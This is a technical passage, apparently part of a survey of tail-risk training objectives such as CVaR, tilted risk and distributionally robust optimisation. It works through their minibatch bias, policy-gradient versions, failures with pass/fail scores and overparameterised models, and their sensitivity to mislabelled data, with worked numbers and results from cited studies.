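The error comes from the threshold. With η fixed at 0, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression gives 0 for a batch with two losses of 0, 1 for a mixed batch and 2 for a batch with two losses of 1. These average to the correct value of 1. But computing a batch's CVaR means minimising over η for that batch alone, which lowers the 2 to 1. A separate minimum for each batch can never exceed the value at a shared threshold, so the average can be too low but never too high. (For rewards the sign reverses, and a small batch makes the tail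 look better than it is.)

Training on small batches therefore minimises a softer objective than the intended one. A batch of two at α = 0.5 gives the "worse of two random draws" rule from the first section, which scores Q at 1.48, while Q's CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1.6. With ten examples and α = 0.05, the tail is half an example, so the batch CVaR is the largest loss. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this averages 0.909, compared with a true CVaR of 0.975. A batch of 100 averages 0.970. Levy and colleagues prove that for bounded losses the gap is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha B}$, and that it shrinks as 1/B when the quantiles of the loss have no jumps. Pass/fail losses have a jump, and the slower rate can't be improved for them.

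The bias mattered less in their experiments than the worst-case bound suggests. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using CVaR and two related DRO objectives. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The bias was small for nearly every batch size above 10. They also measured the computation needed to come within 2% of the best training objective. On the digits, computing each gradient on the whole training set took 9 to 16 times as much computation as using batches of 50 to 5,000, and on ImageNet it took 27 to 36 times as much.

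The resulting models had 17.5% to 27% lower loss on the worst subgroup of digits than models trained the ordinary way. On ImageNet, their accuracy on the ten worst classes was about four points higher, but their average accuracy was about one point lower and their average loss was up to 10% higher.

Levy and colleagues also tested a way to remove most of the bias without using a large batch at every step. Their multilevel Monte Carlo method computes the gradient on a small batch, then adds a correction from a batch of random size, with larger sizes less likely. The correction is the gradient on the whole random batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of choosing that size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the small-batch gradient and the gradient on the largest permitted batch. With a small batch of 10 and a largest batch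 of 10,240, a step uses 110 examples on average. The method has the best theoretical guarantee, but in practice its noisier gradients made it slower than ordinary batches of a well-chosen size.

### Descending on the threshold as well

Another way to avoid the bias is to carry one threshold from batch to batch and train it with the model, using the joint objective from the CVaR section. Each step has two updates:

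$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-s\Big(1-\frac{k}{\alpha B}\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{s}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,\ell_i>\eta}\nabla\ell_i ,$$

where k is the number of losses in the batch above η and s is the step size. At α = 0.05 and B = 100, the threshold stays still when five losses exceed it. If eight do, it rises by 0.6s, and if none do, it falls by s and the model doesn't change.

These gradients are unbiased but noisy. At α = 0.05, even with the threshold in the right place, about 12% of batches of 100 contain two or fewer examples above it, and each of those examples has its gradient multiplied by 20. For convex losses, the standard guarantee for joint descent requires a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/α². Levy and colleagues reduce this to 1/α, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that no method based on sampled losses and gradients can do better in the worst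 case. At α = 0.05, the two rates differ by a factor of 20.

Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, found joint descent hard to use with neural networks. It usually produced numerical overflows at the learning rates they used for ordinary training, so they had to lower them considerably. In an image-classification comparison, joint descent never exceeded 70% accuracy on the training data. Ordinary training reached 85% after 9 passes through the data, and training on a smoothed version of the CVaR objective reached it after 21.

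### Sampling hard examples more often

Curi and colleagues instead change which examples enter the batch. They use the dual form of CVaR, with a sampler that sets the weights to raise the loss while the model is trained to lower it.

1. The sampler starts with equal weights on all N training examples.
2. It turns the weights into probabilities by considering random subsets of αN examples, in which heavily weighted examples are more likely to appear. The probability of drawing an example is its chance of being in the subset, divided by αN.
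3. It draws an example, and the model takes an ordinary gradient step on it, with no factor of 1/α.
4. It divides the example's loss by the probability of drawing it, multiplies by a step size, and raises the example's weight by the exponential of the result.

Step 2 keeps each probability at or below 1/α times its original value, the cap set by the dual form. Training starts as ordinary averaging and shifts toward the tail as the sampler finds the high losses. The method reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes, faster than ordinary training.

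Across their image datasets, adaptive sampling matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower CVaR. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, joint descent reached an even lower CVaR, but its model was nearly useless because it gave almost equal probability to every class. An uninformative classifier can have a lower CVaR than an accurate one. Assigning 10% to each of ten classes gives a logarithmic loss of 2.30 on every image, so the CVaR is also 2.30. A classifier that assigns 99% to the right class on 95 images out of 100, and 1% on the other five, has a mean loss of 0.24 but a CVaR of 4.61 at α = 0.05. The adaptive sampler therefore produced the better classifier on CIFAR-10 even though it minimised CVaR less completely.

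The guarantee for adaptive sampling assumes that the learner can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the data, which nobody can ensure for neural networks. The sampler also needs a fixed list of examples to revisit. A developer could keep a fixed list of prompts, but the language model's responses to them change during training.

### Normalising the tilted weights

Stochastic training on the tilted risk needs an estimate of the denominator in each example's weight. Normalising the weights within each batch gives a biased gradient. With one example per batch, that example's weight is always 1, so training minimises the plain mean loss for every t.

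Li and colleagues keep a running estimate Z of the average of $e^{t\ell}$ over the whole dataset. After each batch, they update it with

$$Z\leftarrow(1-\lambda)Z+\lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{t\ell_i},$$

where λ is between 0 and 1, and then multiply each example's gradient by $e^{t\ell_i}/Z$. For Q at t = 1, the true average is 41.9, so the multiplier is 9.6 for the loss of 6, 0.18 for the 2 and 0.02 for each zero.

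A small λ makes the estimate steadier but slower to follow a changing model. Because the update to Z includes the current batch, the average multiplier in a batch can't exceed 1/λ. This limits the damage when an example with a huge loss first appears, but it also means the example initially gets less weight than the formula prescribes.

### The policy gradient for CVaR

When a policy generates its own responses, changing its parameters changes the probability of each outcome. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient for this case. Let the reward R have density f(r), which depends on the policy's parameters θ, and let v be its α-quantile. Then

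$$\alpha=\int_{-\infty}^{v} f(r)\,dr,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v} r\,f(r)\,dr .$$

A change in θ alters both the density and the threshold v. Since α is fixed, differentiating the left-hand equation gives

$$0=\int_{-\infty}^{v}\nabla f(r)\,dr+f(v)\,\nabla v .$$

Differentiating the CVaR gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{v} r\,\nabla f(r)\,dr+v\,f(v)\,\nabla v\Big].$$

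The previous equation lets us replace $f(v)\nabla v$ with $-\int_{-\infty}^{v}\nabla f(r)\,dr$. With $\nabla f=f\,\nabla\log f$, the result is

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-v)\,\nabla\log f(R)\,\big|\,R\le v\big].$$

Tamar and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the whole episode can replace log f, so for a language model the last factor becomes $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The algorithm draws N responses, estimates v by the α-quantile of their rewards, and averages over the tail:

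$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat v}(R_i-\hat v)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the batch mixes prompts, this is the gradient of joint CVaR.

In ordinary policy gradients any constant baseline is valid, because its effect cancels over the full set of responses. Here the sum covers only the tail, so the baseline must be v. If all rewards were positive, an update without this baseline would raise the probability of every bad response in the tail and leave the good ones out of the sum. Tamar and colleagues give an example where the error from omitting the baseline can be arbitrarily large.

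The multipliers in this formula are never positive, so the policy learns only what to avoid. For the four responses with rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, ordinary policy gradient raises the probability of each good response. At α = 0.5, the CVaR version gives each good response a multiplier of 0 and the bad one a multiplier of −2. The probability taken from bad responses goes to the others regardless of their quality.

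Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. Clearing four lines at once scored 16 points, while clearing them one at a time scored 4 in total, so a player could gamble by leaving deep gaps to fill later. Starting from the same policy, CVaR training gave a lower average score than ordinary training but a better average over the worst 5% of games. The CVaR policy avoided deep gaps more strongly than the ordinary policy did.

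With α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only two games would fall in the tail. The researchers therefore added importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often than they naturally occur and reduces their weight to compensate. This made training more than twice as fast.

### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identified a more serious problem than noise, which they call blindness to success. CVaR policy gradient discards the best episodes, so a policy can succeed often without learning from those successes.

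Their main example is a maze in which the agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 points for reaching a target. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route gives the best average return, while a longer route around the zone gives the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During CVaR training with 400 episodes per update, the agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 20, so none affected the policy.

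The gradient can also be zero. In most updates, the worst 20 episodes had all wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each had a return of −32. The quantile v was then also −32, so R − v was zero for all 20. The same thing happens with pass/fail rewards whenever more than α of the responses fail, which is the flat region described in the CVaR section.

Larger batches don't solve this. Suppose the worst β fraction of returns are all equal, with β greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of any better episode entering the tail during the next n updates is at most

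$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Increasing N lowers it further, because a larger batch is less likely to contain an unusually small share of bad episodes.

### Soft risk and harder conditions

The remedy has two parts. The first is a soft risk schedule, which starts with the mean and shrinks the tail gradually. At update m of M, the tail fraction is

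$$\alpha_m=\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\Big),$$

with ρ = 0.8 in most of the experiments. In the maze, training lasted 250 updates, so the tail fraction fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200. Halfway through this decline it was 0.525, and 210 of the 400 episodes still counted. Chaudhary and colleagues later adapted this schedule to language models.

With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short route, because early training favours the best average. Starting from an ordinarily trained policy had the same effect. Greenberg and colleagues therefore added cross-entropy sampling, which makes difficult conditions more common in training. In the maze, the sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges. It runs some episodes under the current settings, then shifts the settings toward their averages in the episodes with the worst returns. A fifth of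 each batch still comes from the original conditions, so that the quantile estimate reflects the real task. Importance weights correct for the changed conditions in the other episodes.

The sampler draws unlucky conditions more often, while the schedule lets the policy learn from good choices made under them. In the maze, only the combination of the two, called CeSoR, learned the long route. Cross-entropy sampling without the schedule ignored successful episodes as much as standard CVaR training did. The researchers then compared CeSoR with ordinary and standard CVaR policy gradients on two further tasks.

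| Training | Maze, α = 0.05 | Following an erratic driver, α = 0.01 | Allocating servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Short route | Rare accidents | 4 servers by default, slow at peak demand |
| Standard CVaR | Failed to learn the long route | Kept too far back | 8 servers at all times |
| CeSoR | Long route | Safe distance, no accidents | 5 servers by default, more at peaks |

In the driving task, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Standard CVaR training did worse on CVaR than training on the average return, even though CVaR was its objective. A tail-trained model may therefore do poorly because optimisation failed, so a poor result is weak evidence that the objective is wrong.

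Cross-entropy sampling requires control over whatever makes episodes hard. A developer can choose harder prompts for a language model, but the randomness in its responses to a given prompt comes from the policy itself. A later section covers learned samplers of bad outputs, which address this randomness. Greenberg and colleagues also describe their schedule as a heuristic, with no proof that its shape is best.

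### Learning from every episode

More recent work tries to keep the CVaR objective without throwing away most of the data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Their objective is

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big],$$

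where ω is between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ is the β-quantile of the reward. The two terms are equal, so the mixture has the same value as CVaR for every policy, but they lead to different training updates. The algorithm can learn the quantiles step by step from all episodes, including successful ones. Luo and Delage report that this substantially improves on standard CVaR policy gradient and consistently beats the other methods they tested.

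One 2024 approach combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, and works mainly when the cautious and ordinary choices agree in most situations. Another 2024 approach predicts the probability that an episode will end in the tail and scales the episode's rewards by it.

Return capping, a method from 2025, is the simplest to apply to whole responses. It replaces each reward R with min(R, η), where η is the cap, and trains on the average. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, because $-(\eta-R)_+=\min(R,\eta)-\eta$. Suppose four responses have rewards of 8, 2, 2 and −2. Ordinary training subtracts their average of 2.5, so it makes both responses with a reward of 2 less likely. With a cap of 2, the rewards become 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the advantages are 1, 1, 1 and −3, so training reinforces the first three responses equally.

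Capping returns at the current quantile would still fail in the maze, since a cap of −32 makes all returns equal. The method instead caps them at the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy, which in the maze is high enough to reward reaching the target by the long route. This quantile is unknown at the start of training, so the algorithm has to estimate it, and an estimate that is too low brings back the blindness to success.

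## When tail weighting leaves the learned model unchanged

The methods in the previous section help a learner reach the optimum of a tail objective, but sometimes the model with the lowest mean loss also has the lowest CVaR. This happens when scores record only pass or fail, and can happen when a model fits every training example perfectly.

### Pass/fail scores

Suppose a model fails with probability p, and a failure has a loss of 1 and any other answer a loss of 0. If p is at most α, the worst α fraction contains all the failures, and passes fill the rest of it, so the average is p/α. If p is larger than α, the tail contains only failures and the average is 1. Therefore

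$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At α = 0.1, failure rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 40% give CVaRs of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1. The CVaR never falls as the failure rate p rises. When p is below α, the CVaR and the mean rank models in the same order, and the CVaR's gradient is the mean's gradient multiplied by 1/α, which has the same effect as a larger step size. When p is above α, the gradient is zero, which is the flat region described in the CVaR section.

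Other risk measures have the same problem, because the single number p determines the whole distribution of a pass/fail loss. The tilted risk, for example, is $\frac{1}{t}\log(1+p(e^t-1))$. It reaches 1 only when p does, but it still ranks models by p. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves the corresponding result for DRO with any f-divergence. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between distributions that includes the KL divergence.

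Accuracy scores each of a classifier's predictions as right or wrong, but training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, and tail weighting does change that objective. Hu and colleagues show that the classifier's decisions can still stay the same. For the usual substitutes, if the model is unrestricted and the data distribution is known, robust training has a solution that picks the most likely class for every input, just as ordinary training does. If the model favoured the less likely of two labels, the more likely label would have the higher loss, so robust training would give it extra weight and push the prediction back towards it.

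With limited models and finite data, every solution of robust training (strictly, every point where the gradient is zero) is provably also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The tilted logistic loss is a simple example. Let m be the classifier's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its exponential is $1+e^{-m}$, so minimising the tilted logistic loss at t = 1 is the same as minimising the average exponential loss $e^{-m}$. At m = −5 the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. The steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers. It can move the boundary of a limited classifier, but the new boundary may not make fewer errors when the data shift.

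### Groups and randomised classifiers

Tail weighting can still help with pass/fail scores if it applies to groups. A group's error rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so two classifiers with the same overall error can have very different error rates on their worst groups. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training of linear classifiers with two kinds of robust training, one that could reweight individual examples and one that could only reweight whole classes. The table gives results for three of their eight datasets. Each cell gives the ordinary error rate, then the error rate under the worst permitted mix of classes, both in per cent.

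| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting examples | Reweighting classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

Reweighting individual examples raised the ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowered the worst-mix error on only two. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-mix error on seven datasets and left it unchanged on satimage. However, it usually raised the ordinary error, and it requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

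*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the equivalence without using groups. The min(1, p/α) result assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If the classifier instead picks one of several models at random for each prediction, its expected loss on an input can fall between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every input. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Choosing among them at random keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because no input is misclassified more than a fifth of the time.

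Their algorithm trains models in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. It then solves a linear program on validation data to find the probability of using each model. They used 50 or 100 models on four datasets, one of criminal records and three of images. For small α, the ensembles had a much lower CVaR on test data than a single ordinary model. For large α, the linear program put nearly all the probability on the first model, which came from ordinary training. Building 30 models took only three to six times as long as ordinary training because each one started from a partly trained network.

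The improvement comes from spreading out the failures, which moves a classifier from something like model A in the earlier section toward model B. Zhai and colleagues point out that this lowers accuracy on majority examples, and that someone could exploit the randomness by resubmitting a credit-card application until a model approves it. In the five-model example, half of all inputs have a 20% chance of failure, so ten attempts on one of those inputs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one failure.

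### Pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning

If a checker marks each response as right or wrong and prompt x has failure rate $p_x$, response CVaR becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min\Big(1,\frac{p_x}{\alpha}\Big)\Big].$$

As with model A, this objective does not reward improving a prompt that still fails more than α of the time. It also does not penalize making such a prompt worse. Suppose α = 0.1 and two equally common prompts have failure rates of 12% and 4%, which gives an average failure rate of 8% and a response CVaR of 0.70. If the rates change to 100% and 0%, the average failure rate rises to 50% but the response CVaR falls to 0.50. Training on this objective alone could therefore produce a policy that fails about six times as often.

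Estimating CVaR from a small sample smooths the formula but does not remove the problem. With eight responses per prompt, the worst tenth is less than one response, so the sample's CVaR is 1 if any response fails. For a prompt with failure rate $p$, the sample's CVaR averages $1-(1-p)^8$, the chance of at least one failure in eight. Reducing a prompt's failure rate from 60% to 50% lowers the average from 0.999 to 0.996, while reducing another prompt's rate from 12% to 2% lowers it from 0.64 to 0.15.

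On prompts that fail less often than α, the tail objective is just a stronger version of the mean. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, adding the KL penalty gives

$$1-\frac{p}{\alpha}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Multiplying this objective by α doesn't move its maximum, and gives a constant minus $(p+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL})$. So if every prompt's failure rate stays below 10%, a developer who trains on CVaR at α = 0.1 with a KL coefficient of β could reach the same optimum by training on the mean and reducing the coefficient to β/10.

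### Models that fit every training example

Graded losses don't guarantee a difference either, since a network that brings every training loss to zero is optimal for both the mean and the tail. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, met this problem with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among groups chosen in advance. One of their tasks was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Under standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified essentially every training image correctly, including those in the worst group, but both scored only 41.1% on the worst group in the test data.

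Many networks can fit the same training data, so training with different weights could produce different networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of test images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 82% compares majority votes of nine runs, which removes some noise. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*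 (2025), also found that the effect fades.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing training examples had a lasting effect on what networks predicted, but reweighting them did not. When they dropped some images of one class, the networks predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

Reweighting the training examples can leave the final parameters of a linear model unchanged. Suppose a model with three parameters, all starting at zero, is trained under squared error on two inputs, (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and (0, 1, 1) with target 0. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters. The example weights affect the size of these multiples, but the parameters always remain a linear combination of the two inputs. Many parameter settings fit both targets, including (1, 0, 0), but only (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) is also such a combination.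 If training reaches zero loss, it therefore ends at that setting whatever the example weights are.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that reweighting leaves the learned model unchanged for any linear model with linearly independent inputs, even when the weights change during training, as they do in DRO. The result covers CVaR training whenever it brings the CVaR to zero, because the mean of non-negative losses can't exceed the CVaR and so must also be zero. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches the separator with the largest margin between the classes, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights.

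They extend the regression result to very wide neural networks, where the gap between reweighted and ordinary training shrinks toward zero as the width grows. Penalizing parameter size doesn't help much if the network still fits the data. If the training loss stays below ε, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training by on the order of √ε. The two-example model shows the same pattern in the table, which gives its predictions when the objective includes μ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters.

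| μ | Weights on the two examples | Prediction, target 1 | Prediction, target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any positive weights | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.275 |

When μ = 1, the model can't fit both targets, so weighting the first example more heavily improves the prediction for that example and worsens the prediction for the second.

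The theory assumes that training continues indefinitely, and in the very wide networks it describes, the features barely change during training. The wide-network theorem also requires each example's weight to settle at a positive value, while CVaR gives zero weight to every example outside the tail. Sagawa and colleagues found one exception in practice on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst test group and ordinary training scored 60.0%, even though both fitted the training data perfectly.

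### When the weights do matter

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a case where no model can satisfy every group. A company retrains its model on data from its current users, and users who get poor results are more likely to leave. When the company minimizes mean loss, a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model, so its results get worse and more of its members leave.

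In their simplest example, the model is one number θ. One group's loss is (θ − 1)² and the other's is (θ + 1)², and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays for the next round. If 1,000 new users join each group every round, the fair solution θ = 0 keeps each group at about 1,582 users. Suppose chance makes the group sizes 1,600 and 1,564. Minimising the mean loss moves θ slightly toward the larger group, and the sizes become 1,602 and 1,562 in the next round. The gap keeps growing until the model serves only one group. Minimising the worse group's loss would keep θ at 0, and the groups would move back toward equal size, with 1,589 and 1,575 users in the next round.

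Hashimoto and colleagues minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen chi-squared distance of the data, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. They prove that this worst-case loss bounds the loss of any group above a minimum size. For a group that makes up a share s of users, the required distance is (1/s − 1)², which is 16 for a fifth of users. The bound is tightest when losses vary more between groups than within them. In a text autocomplete test with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they report that minority users were more satisfied than under ordinary training and that the disparity between groups increased less.

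A one-parameter model has to compromise between examples, but a large network may do so only if it is prevented from fitting them all. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on the parameters up to 10,000 times the usual strength, or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ordinary training reached only 40.4% accuracy on the worst group in training and 37.8% in testing, while group DRO reached 93.4% and 86.7%. They then tuned the regularisation separately for each method, choosing the setting with the highest accuracy on the worst validation group. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, and includes a simpler method that samples every group equally often. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

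| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the image tasks, but on MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ordinary training. These are strong results for tail weighting, but the researchers knew which misleading feature to guard against and had labelled every training example by group. Zhai and colleagues cite two broader comparisons on realistic data shifts in which reweighting methods mostly did no better than ordinary training, even with early stopping.

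Language-model fine-tuning often stops well before the loss weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and found that the effect of extreme class weights took over 100 passes through the data to stabilise, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for only three or four passes.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a perfect fit is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. That policy maximises the mean reward and the CVaR at every α. A risk-averse objective can therefore change the best policy only if something prevents training from reaching this one, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The first row of this table shows how often an example reference policy gives responses with rewards of 1, 0 and −5, and the other rows show the best policy under each objective.

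| Objective | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −5 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0 |
| Mean, β = 5 | 56.6% | 41.7% | 1.7% | 0.02 |
| Mean, β = 0.5 | 89.1% | 10.9% | under 0.001% | 0.36 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1, β = 5 | 52.6% | 47.4% | under 0.001% | 0.05 |

With graded rewards, lowering the KL penalty no longer reproduces the tail objective. Both the CVaR policy and the mean policy with β = 0.5 nearly eliminate the worst response, but the CVaR policy moves only about a seventh as far from the reference. It also does nothing to favour the response with a reward of 1 over the one with a reward of 0.

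## Hard cases, mislabelled cases and scoring errors in the tail

When a tail objective changes the model, the worst-scoring examples determine the direction of the change. In a labelled dataset, high losses come from both rare but valid cases the model hasn't learned and ordinary cases with the wrong label. Tail weighting increases the influence of both.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples have the wrong label. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05 on a correctly labelled example and 3.0 on a mislabelled one. All 50 errors are then in the worst tenth of examples, so they make up half the tail at α = 0.1, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. In general, a share ε of wrong labels can fill up to ε/α of the tail. The problem gets worse as the model learns the correct labels, because its losses on mislabelled examples become higher relative to the rest.

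The effect on the model can be severe. Suppose the 1,000 examples look identical to the model, so it must give a single probability p to the majority label. The mean loss is lowest at p = 0.95. For any p of at least one half, the worst tenth consists of the 50 wrong labels and 50 right ones, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=-\tfrac12\log(1-p)-\tfrac12\log p ,$$

which is lowest at p = 0.5. With 5% wrong labels, CVaR training has turned a good classifier into a coin toss.

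Now suppose the 50 labels are correct and belong to a small group of people whom the model can't distinguish from the rest. Predicting p = 0.5 might now be a sensible hedge. But the losses are exactly the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the losses alone which case we have.

### Outliers in a real dataset

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples, separately minimising the mean loss, CVaR and a DRO objective based on chi-squared distance. Both tail objectives gave lower test accuracy than the mean, overall and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

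The researchers then trained a model on the mean loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the tail objectives became accurate and stable. This doesn't prove that the removed examples had wrong labels, because reoffending is hard to predict and deleting a fifth of the data by loss must also remove people who were simply unusual. The researchers also flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which is a more convincing test. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both tail objectives became much less accurate and stable.

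### Trimming the tail before weighting it

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution, and it looks for the subset of the remaining size with the lowest tail risk. Zhai and colleagues approximate this within each batch:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Ignore the fraction ε with the highest losses.
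3. Take a gradient step on the CVaR, or another DRO objective, of the rest.

The ignored examples stay in the dataset and can count again in later batches. The table shows the share of gradient weight that several objectives would give to three kinds of example.

| Objective | 50 wrong labels, loss 4 | 50 rare valid cases, loss 3 | 900 ordinary cases, loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 90% |
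| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| DORO, ε = 0.05, α = 0.1 | 0 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Tilted risk, t = 1 | 57.7% | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Tilted risk, t = −2 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

DORO works here because the wrong labels have the highest losses. If the rare valid cases had a loss of 4 and the wrong labels a loss of 3, DORO would ignore every rare case and give 52.6% of the weight to the wrong labels. Likewise, trimming the worst tenth of model Q's examples removes its loss of 6, which represented a dangerous dose in the first section.

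Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, the CelebA photographs, and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
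| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without trimming overlap on CivilComments, and on COMPAS trimming did little more than offset the harm from tail weighting. Trimming also made training steadier. In a CelebA comparison, the standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs was 11.5 points for CVaR, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 for training on the mean loss.

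The right amount of trimming depends on the share of outliers, which a developer rarely knows. On CelebA with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger. The researchers guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. They chose α, ε and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the method needed group labels for validation, though not for training. None of the selection rules they tried without group labels was satisfactory.

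They also prove that the DORO solution has a CVaR on clean data close to the best possible, and that no method can improve on the rate at which the gap grows with ε. Their guarantee for the worst group is weaker. If the root mean square loss on clean data is at most σ and every group makes up at least α of that data, the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

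$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

For σ = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this expression is 3.02. No group of that size could have an average loss above σ/√α = 3.16 anyway, so the guarantee adds almost nothing. At ε = 0.001 the expression falls to 0.95, and the guarantee is useful if the DORO risk is also low.

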